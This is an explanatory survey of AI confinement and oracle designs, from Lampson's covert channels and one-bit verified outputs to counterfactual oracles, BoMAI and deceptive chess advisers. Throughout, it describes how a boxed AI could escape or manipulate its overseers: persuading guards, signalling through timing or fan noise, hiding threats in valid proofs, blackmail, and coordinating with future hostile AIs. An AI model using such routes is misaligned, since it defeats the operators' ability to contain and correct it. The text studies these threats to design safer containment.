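# AI systems that output only a few verified bits: what they guarantee and where they leak

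## Why confine an AI and narrow what it can say

AI confinement, also called boxing or containment, is the practice of running a powerful AI system inside barriers that let it affect the world only through an output its operators have chosen. The physical and software barriers together make up the box. The system inside is usually an oracle, an AI built only to answer questions. LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, a reference page on the forum that hosted much of the early discussion, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The strictest proposals also limit the oracle's answers to a choice from a short list or a single bit, and some release the bit only after a small program has verified it.

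In a verified design, the untrusted AI is the prover, which searches for a proof or a solution. It submits its work to a proof checker, a small trusted program that accepts or rejects proofs by fixed rules, and people outside see only the verdict. This works because checking a proof takes far less computation than finding one. A checker reads a proof once, in time roughly proportional to its length, while a blind search for a proof of n bits has 2^n candidates to try. A weak program can therefore test the work of a very strong one, provided a machine can check answers to the question.

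One reason to confine an AI is that a capable one may arrive before anyone knows how to make it safe. It may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals other than those its builders intended. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2010) said he did not think it a good idea to box (confine) an AI, but gave two reasons to think about it anyway: people have little control over when a dangerous AI becomes possible, and working through the difficulties rigorously is a good first step towards AIs that are safe by design. A more ordinary reason to confine an AI is to test it. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) want containers that let researchers study an AI while limiting information leaks, social engineering and cyberattacks from inside.

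An oracle may also be easier to get right than an AI that acts. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a short companion to a longer paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, points out that libertarians, communists and religious groups would each build different values into an autonomous AI, but would all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately. This specification is much shorter than a set of values. The box is there in case builders fail to make the AI follow it.

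### Answers as actions

An oracle that can only answer questions can still affect the world through the people who read its answers. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* calls social engineering, the manipulation of people into granting access or power, the oracle's most dangerous tool. An oracle could promise its guards a world without poverty or disease, or exploit rivalries inside the institution that runs it. It could also supply brilliant technology with a hidden flaw, or become so important to the economy that nobody dares turn it off.

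The usual evidence for this worry is a role-playing game. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played a boxed AI over text chat against five volunteers, who each stood to gain $10 if they kept the AI in. Three let it out. LessWrong's *AI Boxing (Containment)* adds that the volunteers had approached Yudkowsky and had to listen for at least two hours, and that Justin Corwin played 26 similar games against people Corwin had approached, with many successes and some failures. Yudkowsky never published the transcripts. The games show that one person can sometimes talk another out of a resolution when the stakes are small, but they don't show how often a trained guard would release a real system.

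An AI can still do harm through answers that have been screened for correctness. Christiano's example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture related to the distribution of prime numbers that was still unproved in 2010. A proof of it might be valid and still contain an encoded threat. A program that correctly predicts the motion of galaxies might also be a destructive AI. When a problem has many correct solutions, the AI can choose one for the effect it will have. Narrowing the output takes away most of that freedom. If only two messages are possible, the operators can think through both beforehand, which they could never do for every possible page of text.

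### From Lampson's service program to the boxed oracle

The problem is older than the worry about AI. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who hands confidential data to a service program and wants to be sure that the program does not pass the data on to its owner. Lampson wanted to confine an arbitrary program, including one written to misbehave, and listed the ways out that came to mind. Some are obvious, such as a file left in the owner's directory. Others are less so:

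- The owner must receive a copy of the bill, so the program can encode data in it. Restricting the form of bills cuts the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, though not to zero.
- A program that may only read certain files can still signal by opening and closing them, because another program can test whether a file is in use.
- A program can vary how heavily it loads the machine while an accomplice measures the system's performance. The channel is noisy, but suitable coding gets the message through however small the effect, so long as the effect is not zero.

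Lampson called a path like the last one, which nobody intended for communication, a covert channel. A related path, the side channel, leaks information through a computation's physical effects, such as its timing, power use or radio emissions, whether or not anything inside is trying to send it. The same hardware can serve as both. In *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy imagines an AI that controls the processor's cooling fan and uses it to signal in Morse code.

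Under Lampson's rules, a confined program must keep no memory from one call to the next. The caller must determine everything that goes into the legitimate and covert channels, a rule Lampson called masking, and the supervising system must enforce it, if necessary by slowing the program down. A customer who finds this too burdensome can settle for a limit on how much the covert channels carry. Lampson also conceded that there is probably no rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. The builders of an AI box have the same problem, since they can close only the channels they have thought of.

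In December 2010 Christiano applied this kind of thinking to AI in two LessWrong posts. *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* proposed running the AI under encryption and passing its output through an automatic test, so that people would only have to read output that had passed. *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, posted two days later, describes a hostile genie in a bottle with a filter at its mouth. If the filter lets through any valid solution, the genie can hide a threat in the solution it sends. Christiano therefore had the filter report only whether the genie had found a solution. The filter accepts messages for a fixed time, such as ten minutes, and reports exactly when that time ends, so that the genie cannot signal through its timing.

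The post then proposed releasing the genie if it succeeded and destroying it if it failed, which was meant to stop it from withholding solutions. Commenters objected that an AI might accept its punishment to cooperate with other AIs. Christiano later added a note beside the argument about incentives, saying that the scheme does not work at all. The objection does not affect the one-bit filter or the fixed clock.

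*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) analysed and criticised a range of methods for controlling an oracle. Their companion paper covers methods from Faraday cages (metal enclosures that block radio waves) and concrete bunkers to limits on the output, such as allowing only "yes", "no" or "undetermined". Such limits slow an oracle's attempts to persuade people, but each further question gives it another chance to pass a secret message, and its answers can still steer human development. The companion paper concludes that oracles are safer than AIs that are free to act, but not particularly safe.

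Yampolskiy (2012), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, applied Lampson's term to AI in response to a problem posed by the philosopher David Chalmers. The paper offered a protocol that might delay harm but not rule it out. In lecture slides on containment, Babcock credits it with the strictest possible policy, which is to ask only a small number of multiple-choice questions, on the grounds that a few bits leave no room for hidden messages or tricks. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, disputes that little information means little harm, since a sender that plans ahead can use a single bit to convey whatever matters most.

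### The dialogue on the Zermelo-Fraenkel oracle

Yudkowsky's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* arrives at a one-bit design through an argument between two characters. Alice proposes a safe way to use an AI, Bob finds a flaw, and Alice fixes it. The second half is only an outline, so some of Bob's objections have little support, but the order of the steps is clear.

Alice begins with an AI that only answers questions. Bob replies that its safety depends on the builders' ability to give it that goal and no other. Yudkowsky's *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) had similarly argued that a powerful optimiser that does not share human values is frightening even if it only "wants to answer questions". Alice therefore looks for protection that works even if the AI has the wrong goals. To remove its means of acting directly, she puts the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with no robot arms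 and a single radio link for the answers. Bob points out that the currents in the transistors affect the radio waves leaving the chamber.

Alice next proposes keeping the AI ignorant. It runs inside three layers of simulated machines, or sandboxes, and nobody tells it about the layers or the real hardware. An AI that cannot work out how anything it controls affects the radio waves cannot aim a signal. But a human still reads the answers, and the AI can manipulate the human. Alice then suggests telling it nothing about humans, and Bob answers that it may deduce a lot from its own code. The same problem weakens the sandboxes, because code carries traces of the people and machines it was written for. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* raises a similar doubt about withholding information from an oracle, since the oracle can learn a great deal from any question people ask it.

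Alice now stops relying on what the AI does not know and limits its answer to a few bits, too few for persuasion. Bob points out that the timing of the answer can also carry information. Shmatikov, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, defines a timing channel as one that transmits information by when something happens rather than what happens. A yes-or-no answer that may arrive at any of 1,024 distinguishable moments carries up to 11 bits instead of one. Alice therefore fixes the time of the answer, as Christiano did.

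Bob asks what anyone can do with a few bits. Alice suggests asking the AI which of two policies would better get the world out of danger from AI. She assumes that the boxed AI cannot coordinate with AIs that people build later. Bob says it can, and that any answer it gives might steer the future towards a hostile AI. Even if the confinement has worked and exactly one bit has come out at exactly the right moment, no one outside can check the AI's answer.

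In Alice's last design, the AI outputs proofs of predetermined theorems in ZF. The proofs go into a verifier, which outputs 0 or 1, and thermite then destroys it. ZF (Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory) is the standard system of axioms about sets, and mathematicians can derive almost all ordinary mathematics from it. Its language and rules of inference are exact enough for a program to check a proof mechanically, line by line. Provability is always relative to such a system, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* stresses, so the question to the AI is whether the theorem can be proved in ZF.

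Each element of the design closes a gap that Bob had found or could have found. The operators fix the theorem in advance, so the AI does not choose the subject. The checker tests a proof, so an output of 1 does not depend on the AI's honesty. Only the checker reads the proof, so a threat hidden in it reaches nobody. The dialogue does not explain the thermite, but Lampson's rule against memory suggests that it is used because the checker has held a text written by a hostile AI, and burning the checker leaves nothing to recover later.

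The system outputs a verified bit, which is 1 only if the checker accepted a proof of a statement fixed in advance. The AI cannot produce a 1 for a statement that has no proof, but it can still force a 0 by submitting nothing. A 0 therefore means only that the checker received no valid proof.

According to a comment on Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, another copy of the dialogue, the box is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to a good SAT solver, so set theory is not essential here. A SAT solver is a program that determines whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false in a way that makes the whole formula true. Many practical search problems can be translated into that form.

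Bob agrees that the complete system might work, but calls it useless. As a counterexample, Alice suggests asking it whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable in ZF. Mathematicians now have something close to that answer. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can verify mathematical arguments, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof checkers. According to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026), Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and he dismissed the result as slop. People therefore know that the hypothesis is true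 but not yet why, which is roughly where Alice's box would have left them, except that they can study the whole proof, which the box would have burned.

Even after a proof has been formally checked, experts must still examine what theorem the code proves, as Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. The same applies to Alice's box. Asking whether the bit is true includes asking whether a 1 from this checker, about this formal statement, means what the operators take it to mean. They also have to ask whether anything else gets out through the hardware, timing, or the AI's choice of when to withhold a proof. If the bit is true and nothing else escapes, the remaining question is whether the bit is useful, or whether Bob is right that so little output makes the box not worth building.

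## Oracles that pick from a short list of answers

Bob objected that nobody outside the box can check an answer of a few bits, and Alice responded with a proof checker. Other designers leave the answer unchecked and arrange the AI's incentives so that it gains nothing by giving a harmful one. Their oracles can take questions whose answers cannot be proved, such as which shares will rise or which research team deserves money, but the designers have to assume something about what the AI is trying to achieve.

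Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) start from a deliberately pessimistic model in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. They assume the box is perfect, so the oracle can affect the world only through its answer. In each episode, which runs from the question to the final reward, the oracle chooses one output from o1, o2, ..., on and e. The ordinary outputs earn some reward. The output e leads people to release the oracle, which brings the highest possible reward. Output e might persuade its readers directly or have consequences that free the oracle much later. The only assumption about e is that at least one such output exists and the oracle can find it. An oracle that maximises reward will then always choose e.

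Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the oracle has unlimited intelligence because nobody knows how capable such systems will become or how easily they could manipulate people. A design that works in the worst case should also work in milder ones. Designers can either remove e from the list of answers or ensure that the oracle gets no reward for choosing it, and the paper presents a design for each approach.

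### The low-bandwidth oracle

The low-bandwidth oracle can answer only from a list L of permitted answers. The operators draw up the list and make sure that nothing on it could lead to the oracle's release. In the extreme case, L contains only "yes" and "no". For more general answers, the operators could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow every shorter message, though they would need some basis for the estimate.

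The reward rule tells the oracle what the operators want to know. Suppose L names the companies on a stock exchange, and the question is which share will do best over the next week. The operators read the answer, wait a week and rank the companies. If the oracle's choice came in at rank r, it receives

R = (|L| − r) / (|L| − 1),

where |L| is the number of companies. The best choice earns 1, the worst earns 0, and the third best of eleven earns 0.8. The rule encourages good answers, but nobody has verified any particular answer when the operators act on it.

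Some questions are harder to score. If the operators ask which research project to fund, they never see what the rejected projects would have achieved. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice did. The operators' judgement of "better" can be entirely subjective if the oracle can predict it.

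The oracle must maximize only the reward in the current episode. If it also maximized later rewards, it could give a series of answers that are harmless one at a time but dangerous together. Using several oracles can cause the same problem. Suppose the operators trust any 5-bit message, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Each oracle picks from a safe list L of 32 messages, but together they pick from L × L, the set of all 1,024 pairs, which nobody has vetted.

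Splitting an answer between two oracles is safe if the operators can confirm the first half, reward the first oracle and shut it down before they start the second. If the operators can only judge the two halves together, each oracle does best by sending half of a message that frees them both. The design therefore works for a long question only if the question breaks into parts that the operators can check one by one.

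#### Predictions that make themselves true

The operators read the answer before the outcome is known, so the answer can change the outcome. If the oracle predicts that a share will rise, investors may buy it and push the price up. An oracle rewarded for accuracy has an incentive to make such self-confirming predictions, which come true because they were made.

Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are "top answer preserving". They add a blank answer ∅ to the list, which stands for the oracle producing no output. Writing E for the expected value and o for the oracle's output, a question is top answer preserving if

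arg max E(R(o′) | o = ∅) = arg max E(R(o′)),

where both sides pick the best-scoring o′ in L. In words, the answer that would score best if the oracle stayed silent is still the best one when it speaks. The prediction may move share prices as long as it doesn't change which share comes top. The worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely by naming it, since it then decides the outcome instead of describing it.

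A short list can fail in another way, which came up in the comments on Armstrong's *Contest* (2019), a public call for questions to ask such oracles. Suppose the list contains several courses of action, and one of them would stop a hostile AI that is about to arise elsewhere. The oracle might recommend a different one, because the hostile AI could later give the oracle the maximum reward. In the model's terms, that recommendation would be an e that the operators had failed to recognise. They can check whether a short message could persuade someone to open the box, but they can't trace all the consequences of each course of action on a list.

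The design therefore relies on the AI's motives more for some kinds of safety than for others. If the vetting caught every dangerous answer, the list blocks them all, whatever the oracle's goals. Repeated use is safe only if the oracle has no goals beyond the current episode. Under *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's forum post announcing the work, a reader asked whether this simply assumed that the AI would cooperate. Armstrong answered that designers give the oracle its reward function, so in theory they can make it episodic, and can train the oracle episodically if it needs training.

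That is a good answer for an agent that maximises exactly the reward its designers wrote down, but a weaker one for a system whose goals come out of training. A commenter in the *Contest* discussion objected to arguments that start from what would earn a high reward, and wanted arguments that training will find a model with the desired property. A network that had learned a longer-term goal might score just as well in training as one whose goal was limited to the current episode.

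### The counterfactual oracle

A counterfactual oracle can still output an answer written to manipulate its readers, but it gets no reward in any episode where people read its answer. Each episode has a small chance of an event called an erasure. If there is no erasure, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero and only then read its answer. When an erasure does occur, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system records it, waits until it can measure the true value, and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

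Let F be the quantity the operators ask about, such as a share price in three months' time, and o the oracle's answer. Let I equal 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise. The reward is I × S(F, o), where S is a proper scoring rule, a formula whose expected value is highest when o equals the expected value of F. Armstrong and O'Rourke build one from any smooth, strictly convex function g, meaning one whose graph always curves upwards:

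S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) g′(o).

The right-hand side is the height at F of the tangent to g at o. Its average over the possible values of F is the height of that tangent at E(F). A convex curve lies above all its tangents, so the average can't exceed g(E(F)), and it reaches that value when o = E(F). If g(o) = o², the score is F² − (F − o)². The oracle can't affect F², so it does best by minimizing the squared error.

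Since the oracle gets no reward without an erasure, its expected reward is the probability of an erasure multiplied by its expected score in that case. The probability is fixed, so the best answer is E(F | erasure), the value of F the oracle expects when nobody sees its answer o. Because o is unseen in that case, it has no influence on F and cannot be self-fulfilling.

The same method works for longer answers. The operators can ask many questions at once and add up the scores, or ask for the most likely value of a variable together with its probability. If g is increasing as well as convex, the oracle gets the highest expected score by picking the most likely value and stating its probability correctly.

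#### The 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the difference between the two worlds by training a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. In an erasure, company number i made a profit of 26 − i. Without an erasure, its profit was 70% of that figure plus 60% of the network's prediction. For example, if a company would have earned 6 in an erasure and the network predicted 6, it earned 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 without one.

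The network learned only from erasures, and its squared error fell to zero in those episodes but not in the ones where people could see its prediction. For the company in the example, a perfectly trained network predicts 6, which is wrong by 1.8 when the prediction is public. If the experimenters had rewarded it for accuracy in public, its best prediction would have been 10.5, because the resulting profit, 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5, is also 10.5. That forecast would have raised the profit by three quarters. Training a counterfactual oracle only on erasures makes it less accurate about the real world but removes the reward for inflating its forecasts.

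The experiment illustrates the mathematics but doesn't test the safety claim, because a network that small can't plan an escape. It also shows that the design works best when the answer would be about the same whether or not anyone reads it.

#### What the erasures require

The automated system must be able to score the answer, and the oracle must be unable to manipulate it. To ask whether a medical treatment will work, the operators must be ready to run the trial whenever an erasure occurs. Otherwise, neither the oracle's reward nor its answers in the episodes people read will have any connection to the treatment.

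After an erasure, the operators also must not ask a second oracle the same question. The first oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer, which would bring back self-confirming predictions. A reader of *Oracle paper* proposed having the oracle assume that all its future answers would be erased too. Armstrong replied that its answers would then describe a world in which someone had asked n times and lost every answer. If an erasure has probability ε, that world has probability ε^n, and frustration would probably make the person asking behave oddly. Armstrong preferred to make erasures rarer.

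The counterfactual design depends more on the oracle's motives than the short list does. It assumes that the oracle values only the reward it receives within the episode, not release for its own sake. An oracle that had come to value its freedom could send e every time, and people would read it in almost every episode. The counterfactual oracle is also allowed to write at length, so it would have far more room to manipulate readers than an oracle restricted to a list.

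### The contest for questions

In the 2019 *Contest*, Armstrong offered $1,000 for questions that were safe and useful to ask either kind of oracle. Armstrong's *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020) split the prize for the low-bandwidth oracle between Wei Dai, who suggested using it to predict crime, and William_S, who suggested having it criticise plans. Wei Dai also won the prize for the counterfactual oracle, with proposals to have it predict work that people would otherwise have done. One was to predict the best posts on an AI safety forum over a future period. If an erasure occurred, a program would compare the predicted posts with the ones people wrote.

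In another entry, sandfort combined the designs into an oracle that picks from a short list but receives a score only after an erasure. Its operators would almost never need to work out a score, so they could run many such oracles in sequence, stop at the first erasure, and usually end up with a long answer. sandfort did not think this was any safer than an ordinary low-bandwidth oracle.

The most serious flaw entrants found was in the counterfactual oracle. One entry proposed that if the oracle stayed silent, its users would wait a week and then write the most useful message they could to their past selves. The oracle would try to predict that message. But if a hostile AI took over during that week, it would write the message, and an accurate oracle would deliver that message to people in the present. If the users kept asking oracles, each message could also repeat one from the following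 week, so an AI that arose decades later could send text back through the chain. Armstrong awarded cousin_it $150 for finding this "bucket chain" flaw.

A partial fix proposed in the discussion is for users of an oracle that predicts N days ahead to stop using oracles for N days after an erasure. This breaks the chain but doesn't help if a hostile AI appears within a single prediction period. In this failure, the oracle has no bad motives but accurately predicts a text whose author does. Any oracle that predicts long passages of writing carries this risk. A forecast of one number or a choice from a short list has much less room for a hostile message.

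### The boxed myopic agent

In the designs above, people outside the box read the answer. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) put the reader inside the box as well. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text to a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. The text has a maximum length but doesn't have to come from a list. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens and the agent gets zero reward for every remaining step.

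BoMAI is myopic, meaning it chooses actions only to maximise reward in the current episode. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it has received all of that reward, so power over the outside world is no use to it. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent unambitious.

The sealed room isn't enough on its own, because the agent acts on beliefs about the world that it has to learn. Suppose it has always received the reward that the operator typed. It could conclude that its reward is determined by the operator's decision, or by the number stored in the computer's memory. Both theories fit everything it has seen. If it believed the second, it might try to trick the operator into starting something outside the room that would later alter the memory. Cohen and colleagues needed a way to make the agent settle on the first theory, which is harmless.

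BoMAI considers a huge set of world-models and penalises those that use more memory during an episode. Each world-model is a program that predicts observations and rewards. It may use unlimited memory between episodes but only ℓ cells during one, and its initial probability is proportional to β^ℓ, where β lies between 0 and 1. If β is 0.01, each extra cell makes a program's initial probability a hundred times smaller. A program that models the outside world as frozen while the door is shut needs only enough memory to track the room. A program that computes how the agent's actions will affect the outside world, and how this will change the agent's reward, should need more.

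Cohen and colleagues call a world-model benign if the reward it predicts does not depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode have caused. Their main safety theorem, Eventual Benignity, is that as β approaches zero, the probability that the agent always plans with a benign model from some episode onwards approaches 1. They also prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor. The mentor takes over whole episodes, more often when the agent expects to learn more from them. Because the agent starts with finite uncertainty, it has only a finite amount to learn, so the mentor takes over less and less often.

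The safety theorem depends on these assumptions:

- The true world and the mentor's true behaviour are among the possibilities the agent considers. To guarantee this, the agent has to consider so many that no real computer could run it.
- Any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign uses more memory within an episode than the true model. Cohen and colleagues call this the Space Requirements Assumption.
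- Nobody has tampered with the computer.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, looked for evidence on memory in ten simulated control tasks. For each task, they took the smallest network among the better-performing entries on a public leaderboard and compared its width with the number of variables describing the task's state. Tasks with more variables generally used wider networks. A pendulum task with 3 variables needed a width of 8, while a walking robot with 24 needed 400. But a harder version of the walking task, also with 24 variables, used 1,600, so difficulty matters as well as size. The theorem depends on comparing a model of a room with a model of both the room and the world outside it, and they found no existing data on such comparisons. They present their figures as a sign that researchers can test the assumption,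 not as confirmation of it.

The guarantee also applies only in the long run. The theorem gives no date by which the agent becomes unambitious, and Cohen and colleagues offer only informal reasons for optimism about the period before then. They expect the agent to learn early that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. This is plausible, but an agent that started out knowing a lot about the world, as today's language models do, would not learn in that order.

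An unambitious agent can still give bad answers, because it earns reward for convincing the operator, whether or not the answer is correct. Cohen and colleagues regard this as a fault that people can fix by trial and error, since the agent has no incentive to take over. They are more concerned about blackmail. BoMAI could threaten to damage the outside world unless it received a high reward, and it would have no reason to call off the threat, because its objective gives no weight to that damage. They reply that BoMAI could act on the outside world only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by leaving and doing nothing.

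One variant reduces the output to a single bit. Two agents share the sealed room and argue for opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, and the operator decides who wins. If the door opens early, both lose. This variant borrows the idea from an earlier proposal, AI safety via debate, that a false argument is harder to defend against a capable opponent.

BoMAI's guarantee thus depends on its myopia, meaning that it cares only about the current episode. Unlike the oracles above, BoMAI comes with a mathematical account of how it could learn that outside power is useless to it. But its myopia is part of its definition, and the theorem doesn't show how to give a trained neural network the same trait.

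### Scientist AI

Some researchers would rather build a system with no goals than give an agent safe ones. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a non-agentic system called Scientist AI. Its world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and a second part uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts account for uncertainty, so each answer is a probability averaged over the theories that fit the evidence. Later in 2025, Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

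One proposed use of Scientist AI needs very little output. Before another AI takes an action, Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause serious harm, and a simple rule blocks the action if the estimate is too high. Anyone relying on that decision has to trust the estimate, because no checker can prove it correct.

This approach assumes that training a system to give accurate probabilities produces one that only predicts and has no goals of its own. An agent with its own plans could also predict accurately while accuracy served those plans, so users could not tell the two apart from good forecasts alone. A predictor without goals would have no reason to favour self-confirming forecasts, but its forecasts could still change what happens once people read them. Users would therefore have to specify whether the prediction should assume that people will see it.

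### Human players with dishonest advisers

If the assumption about motives is wrong, people who receive an unproved answer have only their own judgement to protect them. Chess is a convenient test of that judgement because a suggested move is one of a few dozen legal ones, the adviser can be much stronger than the player, and a computer can check afterwards whether the advice was good.

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2021) proposes training two kinds of chess oracle, a friendly one trained to help the player win and another trained to make the player lose. The player gets one at random and knows only the odds. The experimenters would set those odds so that always following the advice is worse than always ignoring it, then test whether the player can do better than by ignoring it. They would also measure how likely the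 oracle must be to be friendly before its advice is worth considering. A threshold of 40% would be worse news for the use of powerful oracles than one of 20%. The paper reports no results.

Volunteers on LessWrong tried a version with people as the advisers. In the game that Zane (2023) describes in *Deception Chess*, a weak player, Alex, faced a chess program that Zane judged somewhat stronger. Three better players advised Alex over text chat. Zane was honest, and the other two, aphyer and Adam, were trying to make Alex lose. Alex knew that some advisers were lying but not which ones.

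Alex won, but afterwards put a 70% probability on aphyer being the honest adviser. Aphyer had given mostly good advice to build trust and planned to betray Alex later, but the program collapsed first. At move 21, Zane recommended an aggressive queen move that aphyer also believed was best. Aphyer talked Alex out of it by making up a danger that the queen would be trapped. Computer analysis later showed that the danger was real, so the lie had saved Alex from a serious mistake. Near the end, Zane suggested a sound sacrifice, but Alex rejected it because it looked suspicious.

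Alex tried to judge the moves rather than the advisers, and found it much easier to recognise a good move than to think of one. That worked against amateurs who misjudged the position themselves. In a second game, the player was new to chess, the gap in skill was wider, and he lost. Short of time, he followed a liar's advice to capture a rook while the honest adviser insisted it was a terrible blunder. Afterwards he correctly named both liars.

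In *AI debate* (2023), Richard Willis posted two chess positions and wrote the arguments of a truthful and a deceptive adviser for each. One position had a fixed script, and all three readers who chose a move there followed the deceptive adviser, including a strong club player. Willis conceded that the two moves were too close in strength to make a good test. In the other position, readers could question the advisers. One reader cross-examined both and decided with 75% confidence to trust the deceptive one, whose move turned a clear advantage into a losing position. The reader had asked about several replies to that move but not the one that refuted it.

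These few informal games between amateurs are not enough to estimate how often a superhuman adviser would succeed, but they do show how the deception worked. The liars misled players largely through their explanations, which raised false worries and drew attention away from the reply that mattered. MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports a similar effect in a randomised trial outside chess, where deceptive explanations from an AI changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. An oracle that can only name a move from a list can't offer such explanations, but it can still name a bad move, and a player who needs its help may not recognise that the move is bad.

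## How much harm a message of k bits can do

A short answer can still do harm, but the AI has few answers to choose from, so we can easily calculate a limit on how much worse its choice can be than a random one.

### The counting bound

Suppose the AI can send any of the 2^k possible k-bit messages. For each message m, let h(m) be the chance of a catastrophe if the operators receive m and act on it as they normally would. Let p be the average of h over all 2^k messages. This is the chance of a catastrophe if someone secretly replaced the AI's message with the results of k fair coin tosses.

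Since p is the average, the values of h(m) add up to 2^k · p. None of them is negative, so no single one can exceed the total:

h(m) ≤ 2^k · p for every message m.

An AI that deliberately sends the worst message therefore makes a catastrophe at most 2^k times as likely as the coin would.

The bound still holds if the AI knows things that the operators don't, even though a message that is harmless in one situation may be disastrous in another. Let s be what only the AI knows about the situation, and let h(m, s) be the chance of a catastrophe if message m arrives in situation s. Whatever message the AI picks, the chance of a catastrophe in that situation is at most the sum of h(m, s) over all messages. Averaging this sum over the possible situations gives 2^k · p again, where p is now the average of h(m, s) over both messages and situations. The argument assumes nothing about the AI's intelligence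 or goals.

A combination lock shows that an AI can reach the limit. Suppose the code has 20 binary digits and an accomplice outside the box gets one try. If the accomplice gets a 10-bit hint chosen by coin flips, the chance of opening the lock is one in 1,048,576. An AI that knows the code can send the first ten digits instead. The accomplice then has to guess only the other ten, so the chance rises by a factor of exactly 2^10, to one in 1,024.

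If p is one in a million, a one-bit message can raise the chance of a catastrophe to at most two in a million. With 10 bits the limit is 1,024 in a million, or about 0.1%. With 20 bits the formula gives about 1.05, which is more than 1, so the bound no longer limits the risk.

### The same factor in neighbouring fields

Computer scientists who study leaks of secret data use the same factor. *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) defines the vulnerability of a secret as the chance that an attacker guesses it correctly in one try. The secret's min-entropy is log₂(1/vulnerability), so a secret drawn evenly from 2^64 possibilities has a min-entropy of 64 bits. A program's min-entropy leakage is how far this number falls once the attacker sees the output. For a program with no randomness and a secret whose values are all equally likely, the leakage is log₂ of the number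 of possible outputs. With 2^k possible outputs, seeing the output makes a correct guess 2^k times as likely.

Smith proposed this measure because the usual one, Shannon's mutual information, is an average and can hide a serious leak. Take two programs that read a secret 64-bit number:

- One publishes the whole number if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise publishes 1.
- The other always publishes the last nine bits.

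The first program reveals the entire secret one time in eight, while the second leaves the attacker a one in 2^55 chance of guessing it. Min-entropy leakage reflects this difference, at about 61 bits for the first program and 9 for the second. The average measure makes the first program look slightly safer, at about 8.2 bits against 9.

A box that limited the AI to an average of eight bits per answer would have the same problem. The AI could send almost nothing for months and then send a message long enough to persuade a guard. The limit has to apply to the number of different messages the AI could send on any one occasion.

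Attackers may have goals other than guessing a secret, so researchers also use gain functions, which score how much an attacker gains from each possible action. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) describes the "miracle" theorem, which limits a channel's leakage under any gain function to its min-entropy capacity, the most min-entropy it can leak for any initial distribution of the secret. A channel with 2^k outputs therefore multiplies an attacker's expected gain by at most 2^k. According to *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (2016), leakage reaches this limit in some scenario, so nobody can tighten the bound without knowing more about the attacker or the secret.

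Statisticians face a similar problem when they reuse data. An analyst tests a hypothesis on data set aside for checking, then uses the result to choose the next hypothesis. After enough rounds, the surviving hypothesis may fit only the quirks of that data set. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proved a limit on this effect in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. Suppose everything the analyst has learned from the data fits in k bits, and any analysis chosen without looking at the data has at most a β chance of going wrong. Then for the analysis the analyst chooses, that chance is at most 2^k · β. The proof is the one above, with the data set in place of the AI's secret knowledge.

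Dwork and colleagues also warn against relying on mutual information, which is an average. If a bad outcome would have a one-in-a-million chance when the message is unrelated to the data, then by their formula a message carrying one bit of mutual information could raise that chance to about 2.5%. A message one bit long can raise it to at most two in a million.

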